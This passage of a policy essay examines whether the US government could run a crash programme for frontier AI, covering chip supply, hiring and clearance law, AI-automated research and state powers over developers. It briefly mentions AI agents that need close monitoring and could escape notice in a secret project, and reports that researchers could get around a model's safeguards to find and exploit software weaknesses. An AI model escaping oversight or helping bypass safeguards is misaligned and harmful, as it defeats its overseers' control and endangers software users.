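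A contract with one company may be a simpler way for a government to get much of the effect of a national project. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 4 million of them in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If Google gave all of this to DeepMind, DeepMind would have almost three times as much compute as OpenAI, without any merger. Google doesn't do this because it earns money from the chips DeepMind doesn't use, partly by renting some to Anthropic. The government would have to make up that lost income.

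### What money can't hurry

Even companies with plenty of money can't always get computing power when they want it. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. A government with another $122 billion to spend would have to wait for the same suppliers.

How long a crash programme would have to wait would depend on what was scarce. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave these typical waiting times in September 2025.

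| What the project needs | Years |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips, bought outright | about 0.5 |
| A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 |
| A very large power plant | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | about 2 |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | 4–5 |

Determined builders can beat some of these times. Elon Musk's xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a government that waived permits and paid for night shifts might do as well. Power stations are harder to speed up. Epoch AI's figure of two to three years is at the low end for large American plants, which have taken two to six, and Berg and Ho cite about five years for plants above three gigawatts. A data centre that buys its power also has to wait for a grid connection that can carry it. Generating power on site avoids that wait but requires turbines and fuel.

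Chip factories are the slowest to expand. A factory that orders new machines waits 12 to 18 months for delivery and then has to install and tune them. Making AI chips also requires high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data) and packaging plants that join the memory to the processor. Memory and packaging limited the output of AI chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*.

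Output can still jump when a customer has ordered early enough. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But a new state project would have no early orders to draw on, so for its first year or two it would mostly get chips that factories could already make and that someone else wanted. Buying those chips would have much the same effect as seizing them, except that the state would pay more and other customers would lose their chips because of higher prices instead of a government order.

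Research takes time too. Going from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ is a 400-fold jump, and a sensible team would make it in stages, because faults that are harmless in a small run can ruin a large one. If the team first did runs 10 and then 100 times the size of Grok 4's, these would take only about 3 and 25 days on a fleet big enough for the final run. Most of the delay would come from diagnosing faults and changing the design, which more chips do little to speed up. Berg and Ho think this work may be partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected.

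Trial runs and experiments also take chips away from the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs of released models made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. A 100-day run on every chip the state had would use 27% of its computing for the year. If the project followed OpenAI's pattern, the final run could last only about 35 days and would shrink from 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to about 0.7 × 10²⁹. A state laboratory could copy what the companies had already learned and experiment less, but MiniMax and Z.ai could do the same and still spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than final runs.

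### What the companies' customers would lose

There are no idle chips for a crash programme to collect. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record spending. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI.

If the government took all five developers' chips for a 100-day run, it would switch off Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which has about a billion users. Anthropic alone would lose about $18 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. Businesses that had built these models into their software would have to find substitutes while other suppliers were also short of chips. Unless the government made exceptions, Pentagon users would lose their models too.

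The state could instead take only the chips the companies use for research. If all five divide their computing as OpenAI does, the project would get about 3 million H100 equivalents, still 3.5 times OpenAI's research share. Customers would keep their existing models but get no new ones from these companies until the state released its own or gave the chips back.

A crash programme could take some of its chips from uses other than AI services. In mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. It owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of that year, so if the split was still the same, that half had two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI had in total. Taking those chips would badly reduce Meta's advertising income, but it would not deprive anyone of a chatbot.

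Taking new chips would be the least disruptive option, because the world's stock is growing so fast. If the government had claimed two-fifths of the roughly 33 million H100 equivalents sold in 2026, it would have had about 13 million. OpenAI's stock would have grown two-fifths less, reaching about 5 million by the end of the year instead of 7 million. Existing services could have continued unchanged, but developers would have had much less new capacity for their customers while demand was already growing much faster than supply.

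## Who would do the research in a crash programme

A government that had claimed two-fifths of a year's new chips would still need researchers who know how to use them. It could hire these researchers as federal employees or contract the work to their companies. It could also move whole company teams to a secured site, as Aschenbrenner expects.

### Hiring researchers into government

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) examines how the US government could bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks of an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model. It considers security specialists who would serve for weeks or months, not a project lasting years. But a crash programme would start with the same hiring laws, some of which let agencies skip the usual competition for federal jobs.

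| Legal route | Who can come | Pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | negotiable, and the home institution can pay | two years, with one extension of up to two more |
| Expert or consultant | anyone | up to about $163,000 a year, or none | may not do the work of regular employees |
| Schedule A, critical hiring need | anyone | General Schedule | 60 days in any 12 months |
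| Schedule A, exchange programmes | people from companies and other outside bodies | General Schedule | four years |

Even these faster routes usually take three to six months. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act would suit a long project, but it excludes for-profit companies, so the government could borrow a professor from Stanford but not a researcher from OpenAI. It could hire OpenAI researchers as consultants, but consultants can't do the same work as regular staff, and a state laboratory would soon employ regular staff to train models.

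The best existing route into government for company researchers is an exchange programme under Schedule A, a list of exceptions to the normal hiring rules. They would receive federal pay, which is far below what they earn now. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, can add new categories to Schedule A without asking Congress, so a determined president could loosen some of these limits quickly.

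Shares would be harder to deal with. Federal criminal law forbids government employees to take a substantial part in any matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. An engineer who owned Anthropic shares and trained a government competitor to Claude might well break that law. She could sell her shares, but not all at once, and she would lose any unvested awards when she resigned. If Anthropic let those awards vest early, she might break another rule, which bars most federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work.

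"Special government employees", who serve no more than 130 days a year, may keep their company salaries, but the criminal rule on financial interests still applies to them. The 130-day limit is about half a working year, which would cover a 100-day training run but not the experiments that come before it.

A federal employee can resign and go back to a company, but she can never represent it before the government in a matter she worked on personally. MIT's lawyers interpret this rule cautiously and tell staff returning from government not to work on the same matter at all. A researcher who had spent two years on the government's main model might worry about what work she could do next.

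### Leaving researchers in their companies

A contract avoids most of these problems. Researchers keep their salaries, shares and colleagues, and the ethics rules for federal employees mostly don't apply to a contractor's staff.

Choosing a supplier can take up to two years under ordinary procurement rules. Once a framework contract exists, an agency can place an order within weeks, or at most a month or two. The Pentagon can also use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many procurement rules. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that these suit a crisis, because they are meant for research and prototypes, though a new frontier model would fit that description much better.

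The government would have less control over contractors than over its own employees. Officials must make the government's decisions themselves, and they need enough expertise to judge what a contractor delivers. One expert told the institute that the leading federal group for assessing AI was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had slightly more than 20 staff in 2025. A group that small would struggle to tell whether a developer had put its best researchers on the government's model or kept them on its own.

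Companies have good reasons to keep their AI researchers, and a national emergency that made those researchers valuable to the state would make them more valuable to their employers too. A company can refuse a contract, as Anthropic did, and a researcher who dislikes the work can ask for another project or join a competitor.

### Moving company teams to a secured site

Aschenbrenner wants much tighter control, mainly to keep out Chinese spies. Situational Awareness lists extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". The core team would work in a SCIF, a room or building designed to stop secrets from getting out.

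Researchers in a crash programme could stay on their companies' payroll through a contract or a joint venture, so their salaries could continue and the federal rules on shareholdings might not apply. But their shares could lose much of their value, because the companies would have fewer new models to sell while their researchers and chips worked for the state. The government might have to compensate the staff. Replacing only the share awards that Anthropic had not yet recorded as an expense in mid-2026, about $27 billion, would cost more than half of what the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure.

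Aschenbrenner doesn't specify what "reduced freedom to leave" would mean. It could be a long notice period, a ban on joining a competitor, or something closer to military service. A strict version would stop people from taking their knowledge elsewhere, but it couldn't make reluctant researchers have good ideas, and it might put off the best candidates, who have other offers and often don't need the money.

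### How long clearances take

Anyone who handles classified information needs a clearance, whether they work for the government or a contractor. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) puts the wait for a Top Secret clearance at 227 days for contractors' staff in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. ClearanceJobs also reported a later average of 243 days for all cases: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to decide. The two totals use different methods, so they don't show that the wait grew.

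The government has sped up investigations. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports that investigations for Top Secret and similar cases fell from 157 days to 60, again for the fastest 90%. But for contractors' staff, the clearance decision now takes longer than the investigation. GAO also found that average times for first Top Secret clearances rose from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

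The council estimates that about 80% of workers under vetting can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes many people who will never see classified information. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that temporary clearances can save several months, but that some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use.

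A president who gave a crash programme top priority could put its researchers at the front of the queue for security clearances, so they needn't wait 243 days. Investigators had more than 152,000 pending cases in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and another 1,000 would add less than 1%. Clearing those 1,000 researchers would cost about $5 million, at a little over $5,000 each.

### What a citizens-only rule would leave

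A shorter queue for security clearances wouldn't help researchers who aren't American citizens. They can't get a clearance, though the government can sometimes give them limited access to classified information. In 2022, non-citizens earned 59% of AI-related PhDs from American institutions, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Many of America's best-known AI researchers grew up abroad. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. Of those who worked at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. The Economist applied the same method to the 2025 conference and found that the American and Chinese shares were each about 35%.

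These conference samples may not match the staff of frontier developers, who publish less than they used to. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, it named 11 researchers. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). But only 15% of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Chinese degree, though The Economist notes that the list included marketing and design staff.

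The country where a researcher took their first degree roughly indicates where they grew up, but it is a poor guide to citizenship. Some foreign students take a first degree in America, and many people who arrive later become citizens. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Suppose a programme wants 1,000 researchers who match The Economist's sample. About 350 would have an American first degree, and if 90% of those are citizens, that gives 315 citizens. The total number of citizens depends mostly on how many of the other 650 have become citizens.

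| Share of the 650 who are citizens | Citizens among the 650 | Researchers left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 380 |
| 30% | 195 | 510 |
| 50% | 325 | 640 |

The percentages in the first column are guesses, but even with the most generous one, more than a third of the researchers would be excluded. Vetting would exclude more, because it covers contacts abroad and past drug use, and some agencies accept almost no drug use. In the middle case, if half of the 195 citizens with foreign first degrees failed the vetting or gave up on it, about 410 people would be left.

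That would still be enough for Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred. But the rule would break up existing teams, which are much of the reason to take over a developer. If each researcher has a 51% chance of being a citizen, a five-person team has about a 3% chance of staying together.

The government could relax the citizenship rule. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist, ran the Manhattan Project's first reactor in 1942, two years before he became an American citizen. Relaxing the rule has risks, since Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, did the same, so citizenship is a weak test of loyalty.

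The government could also classify less, letting non-citizens do general research in their companies while cleared citizens train the finished model on intelligence data. A contract easily allows this division, but a project designed to hide its best general methods from China does not, because the non-citizens would be working on those methods.

Excluding foreign researchers could also help competitors. Ten of the 100 researchers Sheehan and Zhuang tracked had moved to Chinese companies or universities. Yang Zhilin returned to China after his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models.

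### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows research because even people with security clearance may see only the secrets their jobs require. This makes it hard to find out why a training run went wrong, since the cause might be bad data, a faulty chip or a mistake in the model's design. An engineer who may look at only one of these could spend weeks on a fault that a colleague with different access would recognise at once.

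The Manhattan Project had this problem. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described a group of young technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without being told what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman's superiors let him explain the purpose, the technicians began to invent better methods and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman was a great storyteller and may have exaggerated. He had also taken charge of the group, which may account for some of the improvement.

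A secret project also gets little outside review. Millions of people use a commercially released model and find faults that its developer missed, while a secret project has to rely on a small number of reviewers with security clearance. Its own staff may be reluctant to report that an expensive training run has failed.

Recruitment is also harder because the project can't tell candidates exactly what they would work on, and researchers can't show their results to their next employer. Constant monitoring may put off some researchers more than others. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

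Frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret, and their researchers accept it, so a state project should be compared with OpenAI or Anthropic rather than with a university. It could let everyone on the site talk freely, as the scientists at Los Alamos largely could. It would still lose customers' reports of faults and the ideas that new employees bring from competitors, but these losses are much smaller than the gap between secret and open science.

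War also changes what people will accept, as the Manhattan Project showed. Researchers who in 2026 would refuse to give up their phones and freedom to travel might agree if American cities were under threat.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems could reduce the need for willing researchers, because they now do part of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is too high if they overrate Claude's work.

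OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still choose what to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which falls within the period Aschenbrenner gave for a government project.

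Both companies gain from appearing to be ahead, so outside tests are useful. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

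Two papers are a tiny sample. The judges may also have been harsh on answers that differed from their own, and both companies have since released stronger models. Even so, the result fits the companies' accounts quite well. AI systems can carry out much of the work once someone has defined it, but they are worse at deciding what is worth doing and judging whether the answer is good.

### Whether automation helps the companies or the state

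Automating research could make the companies' lead compound, because developers have their best models before anyone else does. Suppose a developer's unreleased model doubles its pace of research, while a state laboratory with an older public model works at one and a half times the normal pace. In a year, the developer makes two years of normal progress and the laboratory one and a half, so the gap grows by six months. The effect is weaker if research has to wait for chips, because producing ideas faster helps little when there are no chips to test them on.

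The same technology could let a state manage with fewer people. Suppose a project needs the work of 1,000 researchers but has only the 510 from the middle case above. If AI systems did 26% of the work and supervising them took no time, the project would still need 740 people. If they did 49%, the 510 would be enough. Supervision does take time, so the AI share would have to be above 49%, but Anthropic's index rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months.

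AI agents don't need citizenship, a salary or shares, and they can't resign in protest. But they require close monitoring, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and a secret project with few staff would have fewer people to notice if its agents escaped.

The researchers who remained would also be harder to replace. If Kirgis and colleagues are right about what the agents lack, a project would depend on a small group with the experience to choose experiments and judge results. Losing 20 of them might do more damage than losing 200 engineers whose work an AI system could take over. Automation therefore gives a few researchers more bargaining power and most researchers less, at least until AI systems can judge research too.

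How much a state gains depends on how it gets its models. If it took over a developer, it would have the developer's chips, private models and records of past experiments, and could continue the work even if many of the staff left. A new state laboratory would start with whatever models companies were willing to sell it, and would be short of experienced people in its first years, when it would most need them.

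## Which powers a state could use, from buying models to owning the companies

A government can get much of what it wants from AI developers without founding its own laboratory or taking them over. The table lists the government's powers over developers, from least control to most. The last column shows which lead each power could bring the armed forces: the model lead (having the most capable general model), the access lead (having military users with access to the most capable general model) or the task lead (being best at a particular military job).

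| Power | What the state gets | US law | Lead it could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying models | use, on agreed terms | procurement law | access; task, if it may train the model on secret data |
| Testing before release | early access | none needed while it is voluntary | access, if the terms allow military use |
| Restricting release | a say over who else gets the model | Export Control Reform Act | access, by delaying others |
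| Owning shares | profits, perhaps a board seat | varies, usually with money from Congress | none directly |
| Priority orders | chips, and perhaps models, before other customers | Defense Production Act | access; model, if it takes enough chips |
| Joint project | chips, weights and staff while the companies take part | contracts, with antitrust protection under the Defense Production Act | all three |
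| Nationalisation | weights, contracts and any chips the company owns | a new act of Congress | all three, if the staff stay |

### Buying a model, or testing it first

Buying models needs no new law, and a president can speed it up by memorandum. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that it told agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

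A buyer can normally use a model but doesn't get its weights, and the supplier can refuse to sell, as Anthropic did. Buying gives the Pentagon nothing that a bank couldn't also buy, unless the contract lets the government train the model further on secret data.

Testing models before release could give the government a head start. Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier proposal had asked for 90 days,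 according to CoinGeek, a trade site.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that a developer who takes part may have trouble contesting a designation, because the evidence is classified and the order defines no standard. The order also sets no deadline for the government's replies and says results will be shared only "as appropriate".

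The terms of access can restrict what officials do with the model during the 30 days of testing, so a tester at the NSA might learn what it can do without any commander being able to use it. But the Pentagon could run its own security checks in the same month. If it finished them in time, its users could have the model on the day of public release, instead of 30 days later as Hegseth's target allows.

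### The 18 days when two models needed a licence

Ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

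According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company reportedly prompted the letter by telling officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. It said they could then use the models to find unknown software weaknesses and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the problem minor and common to other models. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

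On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, he withdrew it altogether, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day.

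The letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation lets Commerce require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Commerce often sends companies similar private letters about chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

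Mayer Brown doubts that the law goes that far. Commerce had never treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the code, wasn't an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't yet have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but 18 days left a court little time to rule.

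The episode still shows how fast the executive can act against one company. One department took Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market with a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter may have given the government bargaining power, though no weights, chips or researchers, because other developers could see what might happen to them. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners and had told officials who they were. It called this a short-term step. The testing order was formally voluntary, but a developer that had watched the Anthropic case would have had a good reason to cooperate.

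Restrictions like these could create an access lead if the armed forces kept a model that everyone else had to give up. That was unlikely in June, because the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

### Owning shares

On 5 June Trump said the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called this a "partnership" and thought it would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders had just argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites press reports that Trump's senior officials had also held preliminary talks with developers about shares or profits.

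The government has bought into technology companies before. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying with grants it had already promised the company. Anthropic has no comparable grants to convert, so Congress would probably have to provide the money, unless the company gave up shares in return for something else. At November's valuation of about $1.75 trillion, 10% of Anthropic would cost about $175 billion, nearly four times what the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure, and half would cost about $875 billion.

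Even buying half of a company's shares might not give a government control. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could still outvote a government that bought all the shares they don't own. As a shareholder, the government would get part of the profits and perhaps a seat on the board, but its soldiers wouldn't get new models any sooner.

Ownership might also make the government less willing to use its other powers. If Commerce had switched off Fable and Mythos while the Treasury owned half of Anthropic, taxpayers would have borne half the loss.

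### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the strongest power a president could use over AI companies without new legislation from Congress. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. The Act contains two separate powers with different uses.

One power lets the government put defence orders first by rating them. A supplier generally has to accept a rated order and fill it before any unrated ones. Orders rated DX, the grade the US-China Commission recommended for AI, also come ahead of other rated orders. A supplier that breaks a civilian contract to comply isn't liable for damages.

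A priority rating works well for standard products such as chips and cloud computing. Suppose the government ordered 2 million H100 equivalents in a year like 2026, when manufacturers probably sold about 33 million. The rating would save time by putting the government at the front of the queue for 6% of the supply, but Congress would still have to fund the purchase. A large site costs $50,000 per H100 equivalent, so the bill would be $100 billion.

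The government's power to put its orders first is much less certain to work for models. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject such a "rated" order if it doesn't sell the item or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms. Anthropic could argue that it had never sold a version of Claude without limits on autonomous killing and surveillance. The government could answer that it wanted the same model under a different contract. A developer might have a stronger case for refusing to hand over a model it hadn't released, or weights it never sells.

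The other power is allocation, which lets the president direct where scarce materials, services and facilities go. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that if the government directed enough computing power to its own project, no company could carry out a frontier training run elsewhere. The companies would remain private, but the effect would be close to nationalisation. She adds that people dispute whether a president could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

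The president can control the general distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably have passed the scarcity test in 2026, when rental prices were rising and even Microsoft was waiting for capacity. The other conditions would be harder to meet, because buying existing models takes few chips. The president would have to argue that national defence required the state to train a frontier model itself.

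The penalty for wilfully disobeying the act is small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to enforce its orders. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years, so a president who used it to take over an industry might not keep that power for long.

### A joint project, or nationalisation

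Competing companies that pooled their chips and researchers would normally risk breaking antitrust law. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from this risk if they work together under a voluntary agreement the government has approved. A joint project could therefore start with the companies' consent and no new law. The state would get access to their weights, chips and staff, and would have the best chance of keeping existing teams together. But any company could leave if it thought it would do better alone.

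The project's own rules could slow it down. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to authorize a board of technical experts to stop new training runs, and wants the project to show that its models are safe before each new stage. These rules would make the project safer, but it could lose its lead if an outside company kept training without them.

Nationalisation would require Congress to act. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. With that authority, the government has taken over whole industries. In 1918 Congress let President Wilson take over the telephone companies. Their managers largely kept running them, and the government returned them a year later.

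The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. At November's share price, Anthropic alone would cost more than the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027.

Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies such as Google and Amazon. A government that took over Anthropic would get its model weights and contracts, but the staff could resign. To keep the models running, the government would also have to pay suppliers the $70 billion due within 12 months or take over the suppliers.

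### What Washington has done so far

The Genesis Mission is the step officials have most openly compared to the atomic bomb project. The executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Under the order, the Department of Energy must combine its supercomputers, secure cloud computing and federal scientific data in one platform for scientific research.

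The order calls for models specialised in particular sciences. It also calls for a working demonstration within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, on at least one problem in a field such as fusion, biotechnology or chipmaking. Companies take part through agreements that settle who owns the results. The order provides no money and depends on what Congress has made available. CoinGeek cites a news agency report that put the budget at $1 billion, half of it from Japan. If that is right, the budget is less than 1% of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today.

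On the scale of control, Genesis combines purchasing with a small joint project. It might give the government a lead on specific tasks in nuclear weapons research or materials science, where the Department of Energy has data that companies lack. The government won't gain the lead in general models, because the order doesn't require one better than the companies' own.

The accord that Trump and the companies agreed on 29 September 2026 gives the government even less control. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House presented an executive order the same day, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six signatories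 on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the government gets no models, chips or staff.

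Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. His post, which RedState (2026) quotes in full, names four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the head of Pentagon research;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Clayton and his colleagues report to the president and his chief of staff. Some of them would be useful in a crash programme. Kupor's agency, for example, could make it easier to hire AI researchers. But their only task in the post is to coordinate the government's own efforts and its dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The post mentions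 no budget, computing power or research staff.

In November the Justice Department launched a task force to protect American AI from foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". His statement suggests that the government was not about to take over the developers.

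None of these measures amounts to a crash programme. The Genesis Mission has one of the three features in Epoch's definition, because the government started it, but it hasn't brought the companies' computing power under one owner or spent anything close to the required share of GDP. The export controls were the most forceful measure, and they only stopped people from using two models. A secret programme could exist, but it would have to hide a great many chips.

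### Who wants the state to do more

People who want more state control have very different reasons, and some of them wouldn't want a race for the best model at all.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. American agencies don't spy on the country's own companies, so China might know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. The Harrises describe how a lab that seemed to be winning the race to superintelligence could then lose it. As the lab got close, Chinese spies would steal what they needed and sabotage its remaining work, and Chinese companies would finish first.

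The evidence is hard to check, because most of the sources are anonymous and some passages of the report are blacked out. But spies plainly have good reason to steal from AI developers, and the Harrises' argument doesn't depend on every lab already having a spy in it. They want new data centres with security built in from the start. They also ask whether the government should nationalise the labs or put them on contract, but the risk of espionage doesn't show which is better. A contract could require guards, vetting and secure buildings just as well as state ownership could, and state ownership doesn't guarantee security, since there were spies at Los Alamos.

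Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarises their August 2026 Guardian article. They think the companies employ leading scientists whose work has public value even if it never makes a profit. They would turn the research side into national laboratories under democratic control and run the data centres like a public utility. Staff would earn public-service pay.

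A financial collapse would remove the biggest obstacle to nationalisation, which is the price of the shares. The US government took a 61% stake in General Motors when the company was failing in 2009, and later sold the shares at a loss of more than $10 billion. But Anthropic held a record share sale three months after the article appeared, so no such collapse had happened.

Schneier and Sanders also want to end the race to train ever larger models. Laboratories run under their plan would therefore be unlikely to give the military a lead in models, especially if low pay drove researchers to Google, which has other businesses to support it.

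Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, goes further and would pay the owners nothing. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and sees its ownership as a question of sovereignty that "the people must win". He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but the act doesn't allow confiscation. The original 1950 act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The government could still use the act to direct the companies' output. The Constitution forbids confiscating the companies without compensation, so an ordinary law wouldn't be enough.

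### The case for private development, and an allied alternative

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects all of these plans. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit sharing. In his view, both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that competition reveals what works because many companies try different things, while a government that owned AI developers would have to decide in advance which companies and technical approaches to support. He would address concerns about AI through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

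The Pentagon's experience partly supports Thierer. It could replace Claude because several companies sold similar models, and it would lose that protection if the state merged the companies. Officials would also have only one project's mistakes to learn from. His argument is weaker against the state taking a small non-voting stake, which would leave the companies competing much as before. It also doesn't show that competition produces good security, since a company that spends more on guards and vetting may fall behind one that doesn't.

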